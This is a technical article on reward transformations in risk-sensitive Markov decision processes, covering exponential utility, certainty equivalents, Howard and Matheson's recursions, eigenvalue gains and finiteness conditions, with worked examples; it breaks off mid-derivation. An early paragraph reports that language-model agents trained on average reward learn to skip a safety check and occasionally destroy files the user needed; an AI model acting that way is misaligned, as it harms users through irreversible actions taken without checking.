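# Reward transformations in risk-sensitive Markov decision processes

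## Markov decision processes and attitudes to risk

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Each choice brings a numerical reward, and the standard goal is to find the rule for choosing that gives the highest expected total reward. Because an expected total is an average, a guaranteed 60 and a gamble between 0 and 100 with mean 60 count as equally good, though many decision makers would prefer one to the other. A reward transformation accounts for this preference by applying a curved function to the rewards, or to their totals, before averaging. The function is usually concave, so a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. With a convex function, the decision maker favors gambles.

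In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Ronald Howard and James Matheson analysed Markov decision processes with an exponential utility function. In their survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit that paper with coining the name "risk-sensitive" and report that the exponential is still the most widely used choice, mainly because it is mathematically tractable.

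Risk-averse criteria are useful where bad outcomes are rare and large. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, give the examples of stormwater systems that must not overflow and cancer treatments that must not do too much harm to healthy cells. They criticize the expectation as a criterion because it ignores everything about a distribution except its mean. Software agents built on language models now raise the same problem. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, consider agents that carry out harmless requests, such as freeing up disk space, and can either check first or act at once. Checking slightly reduces the reward every time, while acting at once usually works but occasionally destroys something the user needed. Dong and colleagues compare the check to an insurance premium, and an agent trained on average reward learns to skip it.

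### States, actions and the Bellman equation

At each time step the process is in some *state*. The decision maker picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the process moves to its next state. The *transition probabilities* p(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. They depend only on the current state and action, which is why the process is called "Markov". The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low, and its actions are to search, to wait for someone to bring a can, or to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and running out of battery and having to be rescued gives a reward of −3.

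A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The *return* is the total reward along one run of the process. If the process has no end, one usually multiplies a reward k steps ahead by δ^k, where the *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1. This keeps the total finite and makes later rewards count for less. Because transitions are random, the return can vary from run to run even under a fixed policy, and an attitude to risk is an attitude to this variation.

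Write V(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can reach from state s. The Bellman equation, from Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, is

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + δ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In words: a state is worth the reward of the best action now plus the discounted average worth of the places that action may lead to. Under standard conditions, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz set out, the equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that takes the maximising action in each state, by the same rule at every time, is optimal. The derivation rests on one fact, that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. That lets the first reward split off from the rest. A curved function applied to the sum breaks it.

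*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand, with discount factor δ = 0.9. In the good state, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but, with probability 0.01, moves the process into a bad state where the reward is −10 at every step for ever. The bad state therefore has value −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100. If the risky action is always taken, the value of the good state satisfies V = 1 + 0.9·(0.99·V − 0.01·100), so V ≈ 0.917. Always taking the safe action gives 0, so the policy that maximises expected return takes the risky action at every step. Under that policy the process eventually enters the bad state with probability 1, and the probability that it has done so within 69 steps is about one half.

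### Utility, certainty equivalent and risk premium

A *utility function* u turns an amount of reward into its worth to the decision maker. It increases, since more is better, and the decision maker ranks gambles by their expected utility E[u(X)]. That number has no natural unit, so it helps to translate it back into reward. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble X is

CE(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

the sure amount that the decision maker values exactly as much as the gamble. (Howard and Matheson write "certain equivalent".) The *risk premium* is the gap between the mean and the certainty equivalent: how much of the average the decision maker would give up to be rid of the risk.

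The curvature of u determines the attitude to risk. If u is concave, a straight line between two points on its graph lies on or below the graph. For a gamble between two amounts, the expected utility lies on that line and the utility of the mean lies on the graph, so E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X]). This is Jensen's inequality, which holds for any number of outcomes. Applying u⁻¹, which preserves order, gives CE(X) ≤ E[X], and the inequality is strict if u is strictly concave and X is not constant. If u is convex, the inequalities are reversed. If u is linear, the certainty equivalent is the mean, and the ordinary Bellman equation applies.

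Dong and colleagues use the identity mean = certainty equivalent + risk premium to compare a policy with the highest mean to a different policy that uniquely has the highest certainty equivalent. Choosing the first over the second always increases the mean by less than it increases the risk premium.

### Exponential utility and its conventions

The exponential utility function is

u(x) = −sgn(γ) · exp(−γx)

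where sgn(γ) is +1 or −1 and serves only to keep u increasing. Howard and Matheson arrived at it by requiring that a fixed sum added to every prize should add the same sum to the certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent works out as

CE(X) = −(1/γ) · log E[exp(−γX)]

with the natural logarithm. When X is the return of a Markov decision process, this is the *exponential objective*, which many authors know, up to sign, as the entropic risk measure.

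Throughout, γ is the risk-aversion coefficient, positive for risk aversion and negative for risk-seeking, and δ is the discount factor. Authors differ on both the letter and the sign of the risk coefficient. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, use β with the same sign as γ here, and mention the lack of consensus in a footnote. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use the opposite sign, β = −γ, as do Dong and colleagues, so a negative β means risk aversion. Bahrami and colleagues and Jonnalagadda and colleagues both use γ for the discount factor. Because a cost is a negative reward, authors who minimise costs also flip the sign in the exponent, as in the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs*, which use (1/θ)·log E[exp(θ·cost)]. Some authors write the utility as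 (1/γ)·(1 − exp(−γx)). Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change rankings or certainty equivalents.

### Fifty for sure, or a chance of a hundred

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.02 chooses between 50 for sure and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's mean is 60. The factor exp(−γx) is 0.135 for a payoff of 100 and 1 for a payoff of 0, so its average is 0.6 · 0.135 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.481. The certainty equivalent is −50 · log(0.481), about 36.6, so the agent prefers the sure 50. The risk premium is 60 − 36.6 = 23.4.

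A less cautious decision maker would gamble. The preference changes where the two options are equally good, which happens when 0.6y² + 0.4 = y, with y = exp(−50γ). The solutions are y = 1 and y = 2/3. The first corresponds to γ = 0, where the equation holds trivially because exp(−γx) is 1 for every x. The second gives γ = ln(1.5)/50, about 0.0081. The gamble is better when γ is below this value, and the sure 50 is better when γ is above it.

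For small γ there is a shortcut. Expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order gives

CE(X) ≈ E[X] − (γ/2) · Var(X)

so a risk-averse decision maker subtracts a multiple of the variance and a risk-seeking one adds it. Pratt, in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted 2013), studied this premium for small risks under any smooth utility: it is half the variance times −u″/u′, a measure of local curvature, which for the exponential equals γ at every level of wealth. The gamble here has variance 100² · 0.6 · 0.4 = 2400.

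| γ | Exact certainty equivalent | Mean − (γ/2)·variance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 78.8 | 84.0 | gamble |
| 0 (limit) | 60.0 | 60.0 | gamble |
| 0.0081 | 50.0 | 50.3 | tie |
| 0.02 | 36.6 | 36.0 | sure 50 |
| 0.05 | 18.1 | 0.0 | sure 50 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | −60.0 | sure 50 |

At γ = 0.02 the approximation is off by only 0.6, because the next two terms of the expansion, about −3.2 and +3.5, nearly cancel. Jonnalagadda and colleagues put the error at order γ² as γ goes to zero, which does not bound the error at larger γ. By γ = 0.1 the approximation has reached −60, even though the gamble's worst outcome is 0. The exact value falls towards the worst outcome as γ grows but never goes below it. Wang and Chapman describe risk-averse methods as a bridge between planning for the average and planning for the worst case, and this utility moves from the first to the second as γ increases.

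Another drawback of the exponential is that a coefficient γ that is sensible for stakes of about 50 can be absurd for stakes of 1000. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a sure 50 with a 5 per cent chance of 1000, which has the same mean, and remark that most people take the 50. The exponential with γ = 0.02 also favours the sure 50, but it gives the lottery a certainty equivalent of only 2.6. Raising the prize to a million would leave that figure at 2.6, since exp(−γx) is already practically zero at x = 1000.

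### What size of γ is reasonable

The unit of the coefficient γ is one over the unit of reward, so restating the rewards in cents instead of dollars means dividing γ by 100 to keep the same preferences. The *risk tolerance*, 1/γ, is an amount of reward and is easier to think about.

Robert Clemen's one-question test of risk tolerance, reprinted in Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance*, is to find the largest x at which you would still accept a coin flip that wins x or loses x/2. Under exponential utility the answer is 2·ln(1.618)/γ, or about 0.96/γ (1.618 is the golden ratio), so x is a fair estimate of the risk tolerance, 1/γ. Someone with γ = 0.02 would accept a flip that wins 48 or loses 24, and nothing larger. At the flip point of γ = 0.0081, the limit is a win of about 119 against a loss of about 59. Companies have much larger risk tolerances. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary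 Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, cites Howard's report that top executives, in interviews, typically show risk tolerances of around one-sixth of the book value of the firm's equity. For a firm with 600 million dollars of equity, that is 100 million dollars, or a γ of 0.00000001 per dollar.

### From one gamble to a process

In a single gamble, a utility function u can be applied only to the payoff, but in a Markov decision process it can be applied to each reward, to the return of the whole run, or, at every step, to the value of what follows. These are different problems, because applying a nonlinear u to a sum of rewards generally doesn't give the same result as applying u to each reward and then summing.

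Thoppe and colleagues apply the risk adjustment to the value of the next state. In their two-state process, they set the risk-aversion coefficient to 0.1, which is a risk tolerance of 10, while the bad state is worth −100. After the risky action, the next state is worth 0 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01, for an average of −1. Its certainty equivalent is −10 · log(0.99 + 0.01·exp(10)), or about −54. The risky action is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 · (−54), or −47.6, against 0 for the safe one, which reverses the risk-neutral preference by a wide margin. The mean-variance formula would give a certainty equivalent of about −6, because a loss this rare adds little to the variance, even though the exponential magnifies it enormously.

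## Howard and Matheson's exponential transformation

Howard and Matheson added up the rewards along a run and applied the utility function once, to the total. The decision maker ranks policies by the certainty equivalent of that total. With most utility functions, the best action in a state can depend on how much reward the decision maker has already collected, which makes the problem harder to solve. Howard and Matheson avoided this with one assumption about preferences, which leaves only utility functions for which the reward already collected does not affect the best action.

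### The delta property

The assumption is the *delta property*, the requirement about fixed sums that led them to the exponential:

CE(X + Δ) = CE(X) + Δ

Here Δ is any sum added to every prize. The agent with γ = 0.02 in the earlier example valued a 60 per cent chance of 100, and nothing otherwise, at 36.6. If both prizes rise by 500, so that the gamble pays 600 or 500, the same agent should value it at 536.6. The risk premium is 23.4 for every Δ.

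The delta property doesn't hold for many people, including anyone who becomes less cautious as they get richer. Someone with logarithmic utility, for example, would give up 8.4 of the mean to avoid the risk if the prizes were 200 and 100, but only 2.2 if they were 600 and 500.

What it leaves is a short list. Fix Δ and define a shifted utility function u_Δ(x) = u(x + Δ). The certainty equivalent of X under u_Δ is CE(X + Δ) − Δ, which equals CE(X) by the delta property. So u and u_Δ give every gamble the same certainty equivalent. Two utility functions can do that only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. (Rescale both to equal 0 at some low prize and 1 at some high prize. Any amount x in between is the certainty equivalent of a gamble on those two prizes, with some probability p of the high one, and both functions must then equal p at x.) Hence

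u(x + Δ) = a(Δ) · u(x) + b(Δ), with a(Δ) > 0.

Dividing the second derivative of this equation with respect to x by the first cancels the factor a(Δ), so the ratio −u″/u′ has the same value at x + Δ as at x. Since Δ was arbitrary, the ratio is the constant γ. When γ = 0, the solution of u″ = −γu′ is a straight line. Otherwise, it is −sgn(γ)·exp(−γx), up to a positive multiple and an added constant.

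The derivation assumes that u is smooth. *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* states the result in both directions, under regularity conditions, and weakens the requirement to one that six families of utility functions satisfy, including the quadratic and the sum of two exponentials. The result holds only for certainty equivalents of the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, does not have this form, but adding a fixed sum to every outcome still shifts it by that sum. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note this property for the wider class of measures they survey.

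### Rewards as multipliers

Let r be the reward for the next step and v the certainty equivalent of everything after it. Then

u(r + v) = −sgn(γ) · exp(−γ(r + v)) = exp(−γr) · u(v)

so a reward that would have been added to the future now multiplies its utility. With γ = 1, a reward of 2 multiplies it by exp(−2), about 0.135. For a risk-averse decision maker utilities are negative, so a multiplier below 1 is an improvement.

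A short online summary, *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes*, sets out the recursions that Howard and Matheson built on this. Write u_i(n) for the expected utility in state i with n steps to go, and let the reward r_ij depend on both ends of the move from i to j. With no choices to make,

u_i(n+1) = Σ_j p_ij · exp(−γ r_ij) · u_j(n)

If state i offers several actions k, each with its own probabilities and rewards, the decision maker takes the largest of these sums:

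u_i(n+1) = max over k of Σ_j p_ij^k · exp(−γ r_ij^k) · u_j(n)

This is value iteration for a process of finite length. It starts with no steps left and works backwards, and the action that attains the maximum is the best one for that state and that number of remaining steps. Since u is increasing, one can run it in units of reward instead, with v_i(n) for the certainty equivalent of being in state i with n steps to go:

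v_i(n+1) = max over k of −(1/γ) · log Σ_j p_ij^k · exp(−γ(r_ij^k + v_j(n)))

Neither form depends on the rewards already collected. Having collected R multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same positive number, exp(−γR), so the ranking of the options stays the same. With other curved utility functions, the ranking can depend on R, so the decision maker has to keep track of it.

A small example with γ = 1 has two states. A step from state 1 earns a reward of 0, a step from state 2 earns 2, and a fair coin picks the next state. In state 1, the agent can instead take a reward of −1.2 and move to state 2 with certainty.

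| Steps left | State 1, wait | State 1, pay 1.2 | Better | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.2 | wait | 2 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.8 | pay | 2.566 |
| 3 | 1.335 | 1.366 | pay | 3.335 |

With one step left, paying has no benefit. With two left, waiting gives an even chance of 0 or 2 on the last step, which has a certainty equivalent of −log(0.5 + 0.5·exp(−2)) = 0.566, while paying gives −1.2 + 2 = 0.8. With three left, waiting in state 1 gives an even chance of 0.8 or 2.566, which has a certainty equivalent of 1.335, while paying gives slightly more, −1.2 + 2.566 = 1.366. A risk-neutral decision maker would wait in all three cases, because being in state 2 is worth 2 more on average than being in state 1, and waiting already gives a half chance of moving there. Paying therefore adds at most 1 to the expected reward, less than its cost of 1.2.

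### The long run

For a process that runs on indefinitely the total has no limit, and the natural quantity is the certainty equivalent per step. Take a fixed policy and collect the multipliers in a matrix Q with entries

q_ij = p_ij · exp(−γ r_ij)

The recursion says u(n) = Qⁿ·u(0). The rows of Q do not add up to 1, so Q is not a transition matrix, but none of its entries is negative. If every state can reach every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem on such matrices applies: Q has a largest eigenvalue λ, which is positive, and a matching eigenvector with only positive entries. Over many steps Qⁿ grows or shrinks like λⁿ. The certainty equivalent of n steps is therefore about −(1/γ)·log(λⁿ), and per step it is

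g = −(1/γ) · log λ

which Howard and Matheson call the certain equivalent gain. The starting state adds only a bounded amount. If the chain is also aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a state do not fall into a fixed cycle, then v_i(n) − n·g settles to a constant that depends on i. These constants, fixed up to a common shift, are the *relative certainty equivalents*.

Take the two states again without the option of paying, still with γ = 1. Under the fair coin,

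Q = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5·exp(−2), 0.5·exp(−2)]

with the rows separated by a semicolon. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.5 + 0.5·exp(−2), about 0.568, and the gain is 0.566. Now let each state persist with probability 0.9 instead. The 0.5s become 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it, λ rises to about 0.902, and the gain falls to 0.103. The mean reward is 1 per step in both chains, because both spend half their time in each state.

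| γ | Gain, fair coin | Gain, each state persists with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.434 | 1.897 |
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.139 | 0.021 |

Persistence groups the good steps together and the bad steps together, so the total reward varies more. The variance of the total grows by about 9 per step in the persistent chain and by 1 per step with the coin. At γ = 0.1, the mean-variance formula gives 0.55 for the persistent chain, while the exact gain is 0.616.

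If the persistent chain starts in state 1 and runs for 100 steps, the mean total reward is 95 and the certainty equivalent at γ = 1 is about 10.2. Runs that never leave state 1 collect nothing. They have probability 0.9⁹⁹, roughly one in 34,000, but account for about 81 per cent of the average of exp(−total), which determines the certainty equivalent. They also cap the gain at −log 0.9 = 0.105, whatever the reward in state 2. An objection to valuing a prospect with a mean of 95 at 10 because of such a rare event is an objection to γ = 1 at these stakes. By the coin-flip test of risk tolerance, a person with γ = 1 turns down an even chance of winning 1 or losing 0.5.

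### Policy iteration

Value iteration finds the best action for each number of steps left. For a process that never ends, Howard and Matheson wanted the stationary policy with the highest gain. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step. Computing an eigenvalue for every such policy is impractical except in small cases, since 20 states with 3 actions each already allow about 3.5 billion of them. Howard and Matheson's procedure instead alternates between two steps.

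The first is evaluation. For the present policy, solve

exp(−γ(g + v_i)) = Σ_j p_ij · exp(−γ(r_ij + v_j))

for the gain g and the relative certainty equivalents v_i, with v set to 0 in the last state. This is the eigenvalue problem in other clothes: with x_i = exp(−γ v_i) and λ = exp(−γ g) it becomes λx = Qx. The second is improvement. In each state, switch to the action k with the largest value of

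−(1/γ) · log Σ_j p_ij^k · exp(−γ(r_ij^k + v_j))

keeping the old action if nothing beats it. Then evaluate the new policy, and stop when no state changes.

In the example with the option of paying 1.2, the procedure starts from the policy that always waits. Evaluation gives g = 0.566, with v_1 = −2 and v_2 = 0. In state 1, waiting scores −log(0.5·exp(2) + 0.5) = −1.434 and paying scores −1.2 + 0, so the decision maker switches to paying. The new policy has λ = 0.509, g = 0.675 and v_1 = −1.875. Waiting now scores −1.325, which is still less than −1.2, so the procedure stops. The switch lowers the mean reward per step from 1 to 0.933 and raises the gain by 0.109.

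Each policy improvement increases the gain. Suppose γ > 0, and let Q′ be the matrix of the new policy. Improvement means that Q′x ≤ λx in every row, with strict inequality in at least one. If all states communicate under the new policy, Q′ has a left eigenvector y with only positive entries and eigenvalue λ′, so λ′·(y·x) = yQ′x < λ·(y·x). Hence λ′ < λ, and a smaller eigenvalue means a larger gain. The procedure therefore never returns to an earlier policy, and since there are finitely many policies, it must end.

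At that point no action improves any state, so for γ > 0

λ x_i = min over k of Σ_j q_ij^k · x_j

This is the optimality equation of the long-run problem. Every policy, including one that changes its rule over time, has Qx ≥ λx at each step, so the average of exp(−γ·total) over n steps can't shrink faster than λⁿ, and no policy can beat the gain g. *Risk Sensitive MDPs* states the corresponding theorem for costs, that any constant and any bounded function satisfying the equation give the optimal value and an optimal stationary policy. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz print the equation without its logarithm, which may confuse readers who try to use it. Anantharam and Borkar (2015), in *A Variational Formula for Risk-Sensitive Reward*, treat the case where the decision maker maximises the growth rate. They interpret the optimal multiplier per step as the eigenvalue of a single nonlinear operator that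 applies the best action in each row.

### Sums of rewards, and one attitude to risk

Howard and Matheson's 1972 method applies the exponential to the total reward, although the factors exp(−γ r_ij) enter the matrix one reward at a time. Replacing each reward r by −exp(−γr) and maximising the average would instead give the fair-coin chain and the persistent chain the same score at γ = 1, −0.568, because both spend half their steps in each state. Howard and Matheson's gains for the two chains are 0.566 and 0.103. These differ because the factors multiply along the run, so it matters whether the zeros are scattered or come in long stretches. The two calculations agree for the coin (−log 0.568 = 0.566) only because its rewards are independent from step to step.

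The paper is also narrower than a theory of risk-sensitive choice. It treats constant risk aversion, or constant appetite for risk, and nothing else. Nor do its equations contain a discount factor, although Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz introduce the criterion with one and trace it to Howard and Matheson. With discounting, as Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, point out, the value at coefficient γ depends on the value at γδ one step later, and a stationary policy may no longer be optimal. (Their labels need care: they minimise the expected exponential of a cost and call a positive coefficient risk-seeking, when it penalises large costs more than in proportion.)

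The abstract of Rothblum's *Multiplicative Markov Decision Chains* (1984) lists two treatments of multiplicative chains before Howard and Matheson's, namely Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957) and a 1967 paper by Mandl on maximising the characteristic root, or largest eigenvalue, of positive matrices. Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper interpreted the eigenvalue in terms of utility, converting it into the guaranteed reward per step that a decision maker would accept in place of the uncertain rewards.

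### When the gain depends on the start

The eigenvalue argument assumes that the whole state space forms one aperiodic communicating class under every stationary policy, as Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2005) state in *A Characterization of the Optimal Risk-Sensitive Average Cost*. Every state must be able to reach every other, so the assumption fails if even one stationary policy can trap the process permanently in part of the state space.

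Ordinary average-reward problems allow this condition to be relaxed considerably, because *transient* states, which the process eventually leaves for ever, have no effect on the long-run average. With an exponential, they can affect the gain. Suppose state 2 of the persistent chain is made permanent, so that the process leaves state 1 with probability 0.1 per step and then collects 2 per step for ever. The mean reward per step tends to 2 from either start, and the gain from state 2 is also 2. From state 1, the average of exp(−γ·total) contains one term that shrinks like 0.9ⁿ, from the runs still in state 1, and another that shrinks like exp(−2γn). The term that shrinks more slowly determines the gain. If γ is above −log(0.9)/2, about 0.053, that is the 0.9ⁿ term, and the gain from state 1 is −log(0.9)/γ, or 0.105 at γ = 1. This is about a twentieth of the reward per step in state 2, even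 though the process is certain to reach that state eventually.

Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández give a more extreme example, stated in costs. State 0 costs nothing and is never left, while states 1 and 2 cost 1 and 2 per step. The process stays in state 1 with probability ρ and in state 2 with probability ρ², and otherwise moves to state 0. In state 1 the decision maker may also choose to move to state 2, but this never helps. The long-run expected cost per step is 0 from every state. If ρ·exp(γ) > 1, however, the optimal risk-sensitive cost per step is 1 + log(ρ)/γ from state 1 and twice that from state 2. With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, these costs are 0.307 and 0.614. The optimality equation with a single constant then has no solution. It also has no solution when ρ·exp(γ) = 1, although the optimal cost is 0 from every state, so a constant optimal cost does not guarantee a solution. When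 ρ·exp(γ) < 1, the optimal cost is 0 from every state and the equation has a solution.

Risk-seeking decision makers run into the mirror image. Sladký (2008), in *Growth Rates and Average Optimality in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Chains*, has a four-state chain in which the process may linger in two states, earning 1 for every move between or within them, before it falls into two others that pay nothing. At each step it remains in the paying pair with probability 0.5. Once γ is below −log 2, about −0.693, the exponential magnifies the rare long stays faster than their probability falls, and the gain from the paying pair is positive while the gain from the other pair is 0. (Sladký's own γ has the opposite sign.)

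Sladký also gives an exact condition for a single policy to have an eigenvector with only positive entries. The states divide into classes whose members can all reach one another, each with its own block of Q and its own largest eigenvalue. A positive eigenvector exists exactly when the classes the process cannot leave all share the largest eigenvalue and every other class has a strictly lower one. In the two-state example with state 2 permanent, the largest eigenvalue at γ = 1 is 0.9 and belongs to state 1, which the process does leave, so the condition fails. For the choice among policies, Sladký works mainly with the largest growth rate and treats the smallest separately. If some stationary policy attains the largest eigenvalue with a positive eigenvector that solves the optimality equation, that policy is optimal from every start. Otherwise he splits the states into groups with a constant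 growth rate in each. If every policy has a single class of recurrent states, the ones to which the process keeps returning, the condition holds for γ close enough to 0, because eigenvalues change continuously with the entries of the matrix.

Rothblum had already dropped the earlier work's two restrictions, to communicating aperiodic chains and to stationary policies. He also replaced the criterion of maximising the largest eigenvalue, which compares only growth rates and so can't separate two policies that grow at the same rate when one is always ahead by a constant factor. His cumulative average criteria are more sensitive, and he proved by construction that an optimal policy exists among all policies. If at least one stationary policy has a matrix that is not nilpotent (a nilpotent matrix has a power equal to zero, so all growth stops after a fixed number of steps), his policy improvement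 algorithm finds a stationary optimum. Otherwise, an optimal policy still exists, but usually no stationary policy is optimal.

Infinite state spaces require stronger conditions. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, Borkar and Meyn (2002) established the optimality equation for countably many states under a simple growth condition on the one-step cost. Zhang and colleagues credit Borkar and Meyn with obtaining optimal stationary policies for unbounded costs, and with value and policy iteration methods for finding them. For general state spaces, where authors often approach the long-run problem through discounted problems, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that a solution requires |γ| to be small, either explicitly or through another condition that implies it. The one exception they name is a model whose next state does not depend on the present one, as in the fair coin example.

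For finite problems, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024) show in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control* that, under two mixing conditions, the optimality equation has one solution for every γ, up to a constant added to the relative values, and the stationary policy it yields is optimal. The first condition is that any two states, under any actions, must share at least one possible next state. The second is that for some number of steps N, under any policy, the probability of being in a given state after N steps differs between any two starting states by at most a fixed factor. The example with the option of paying satisfies both conditions, with N = 2.

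They also asked how the best policy changes with γ. The line of possible γ values splits into countably many closed intervals, and a single policy is optimal inside each one, apart from ties by symmetry and isolated exceptions. The example has two intervals, with waiting optimal for every γ below about 0.411, including all risk-seeking values, and paying optimal above it. A modest error in estimating someone's risk aversion therefore doesn't change the optimal policy unless the estimate is near a boundary. It also follows that if the risk-neutral problem has a unique optimal stationary policy, that policy remains optimal for small enough γ of either sign. The sequel, *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026), covers discounted rewards.

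### Infinite expected utility

Some processes end on their own, such as when a robot reaches its goal or a project finishes. Their natural objective is the total undiscounted reward. The multiplicative recursion still applies, but the expected utility may be infinite or undefined.

Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, give an example with one decision, between two ways of trying to reach a goal. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, and the reward per attempt is −1 for the first way and −2 for the second. The first gives a higher total for any number of attempts. The average number of attempts is two, so the mean totals are −2 and −4. With γ = log 2, about 0.693, each extra attempt halves the probability and at least doubles exp(−γ·total). The terms in the expected utility sum therefore never shrink, and both policies have an expected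 utility of minus infinity. Both are then optimal by definition, so a planner would have no reason to avoid the second. At γ = 0.5, the first has a certainty equivalent of about −3.09, while the second's is still minus infinity. Both are finite only for γ below 0.347.

This problem has the same cause as the odd gains of transient states. Liu and Koenig prove that under a stationary policy the probability of still being in a transient state after t steps falls at least geometrically, like ρᵗ for some ρ below 1, while the rewards accumulate only linearly. An exponential utility turns that linear growth into geometric growth, so the outcome depends on which rate is larger. For a risk-averse decision maker who receives a reward of −c per step, the expected utility is finite if ρ·exp(γc) is below 1, which reaching the goal with certainty does not guarantee.

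Their conditions depend on the signs of the rewards:

| Rewards | Risk-averse (γ > 0) | Risk-seeking (γ < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| All ≥ 0 | optimal value always finite | finite if every policy has finite value from every state |
| All ≤ 0 | finite if some policy has finite value from every state | optimal value always finite |

In all four cells a stationary deterministic policy is optimal whenever the values are finite. Mixed rewards are harder because the expected utility may have no limit. For example, a process that alternates between +1 and −1 forever has totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Liu and Koenig rule this out by requiring that, for each policy and starting state, the expected total of either the positive or the negative rewards be finite. They then derive conditions for several families of utility function. With mixed rewards, most of these results cover only stationary policies,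 and their extension to other policies is a conjecture.

Bertsekas (2016), in *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming*, analyses the same problems using the matrix. He considers a finite set of states plus a terminal one, minimises the expected exponential of total cost, and allows both positive and negative costs. For a given policy, Q is the matrix of multipliers among the non-terminal states. He calls the policy *contractive* if Qⁿ tends to zero, which happens when all eigenvalues of Q lie strictly inside the unit circle. In Liu and Koenig's example, Q is a single number, which is 0.5·exp(γ) for the lower-cost way of trying. At γ = log 2 it equals 1, so the policy is not contractive even though it reaches the goal with probability 1.

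If at least one policy is contractive, every non-contractive policy has infinite cost from some state, and the action sets satisfy a technical condition, then the theory is as strong as in the discounted case. The optimal cost is the unique solution of Bellman's equation, and forms of value and policy iteration find it. Earlier results by Denardo and Rothblum and by Patek needed stronger assumptions, such as a finite set of actions or strictly positive costs.

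Without that assumption on the non-contractive policies, the optimal cost may not solve Bellman's equation, and value iteration and policy iteration may not find an optimal policy. Value iteration can fail even when the optimal cost does solve the equation. Suppose that in a single state the decision maker can stay at no cost or quit at a cost of 1, which ends the process. Staying for ever has a total cost of 0, so its expected exponential is 1, which is the optimum. Bellman's equation is J = min(J, exp(γ)), and every number from 0 to exp(γ) solves it. Value iteration stays at 1 if it starts there, but from any guess above exp(γ) it drops to exp(γ), the value of quitting, and stays there. Quitting is the only contractive policy and its value is the largest solution, which agrees with Bertsekas's general result that the best cost among contractive policies is the largest solution of the equation.

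## Transforming each reward, the total, or the value of what follows

Anyone with a program that maximises expected reward can easily try risk aversion by replacing each reward with a concave function of it and running the program unchanged. Howard and Matheson instead applied the exponential to the total reward. Thoppe and colleagues applied it at every step to the value of what follows, in the two-state process with the bad state. These methods are equivalent for a single gamble but can disagree once there are two steps.

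### Each reward

Suppose one process pays either +1 twice or −1 twice, and another pays either +1 then −1 or −1 then +1, each with probability one half. In both processes, each step's reward is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so applying any function f to each reward gives an expected sum of f(1) + f(−1). But the first process totals +2 or −2, which has a certainty equivalent of about −1.33 at γ = 1, while the second process always totals 0.

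The expected sum of transformed per-step rewards depends only on how often each reward occurs at each time step, whereas the risk of the total also depends on which rewards occur together in the same trajectory. Discounting does not remove this difference, because the weight on a reward depends only on its time step.

A function applied to each reward has an effect even when nothing is random. Under −exp(−r), two sure rewards of 1 score −0.74, while a sure 0 followed by a sure 2 scores −1.14. Both streams total 2, but the agent would give up some of that total to receive its rewards more evenly over time. This may suit a household that consumes its income as it arrives, but not an investor who looks only at the final balance. Economists have long wanted to set risk aversion separately from the willingness to shift consumption between periods, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a recursion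 by Epstein and Zin (1989) with one parameter for each.

Replacing the fixed function f with a cleverer choice of rewards would mostly not help, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. If two such reward functions, with the same states, actions and discount factor of at least 0.5, rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order by return, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markovian reward has a return equal to the exponential, a power, the logarithm or the standard quadratic utility of another reward's return, unless that other reward is trivial.

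For the exponential a few lines suffice, and they work for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose some reward r̃(s, a) gave the return −exp(−γG) on every run, where G is the original return. Split off the first step, so that G = r + δg, with g the return from the next step on. Then

−exp(−γr) · exp(−γδg) = r̃ − δ · exp(−γg)

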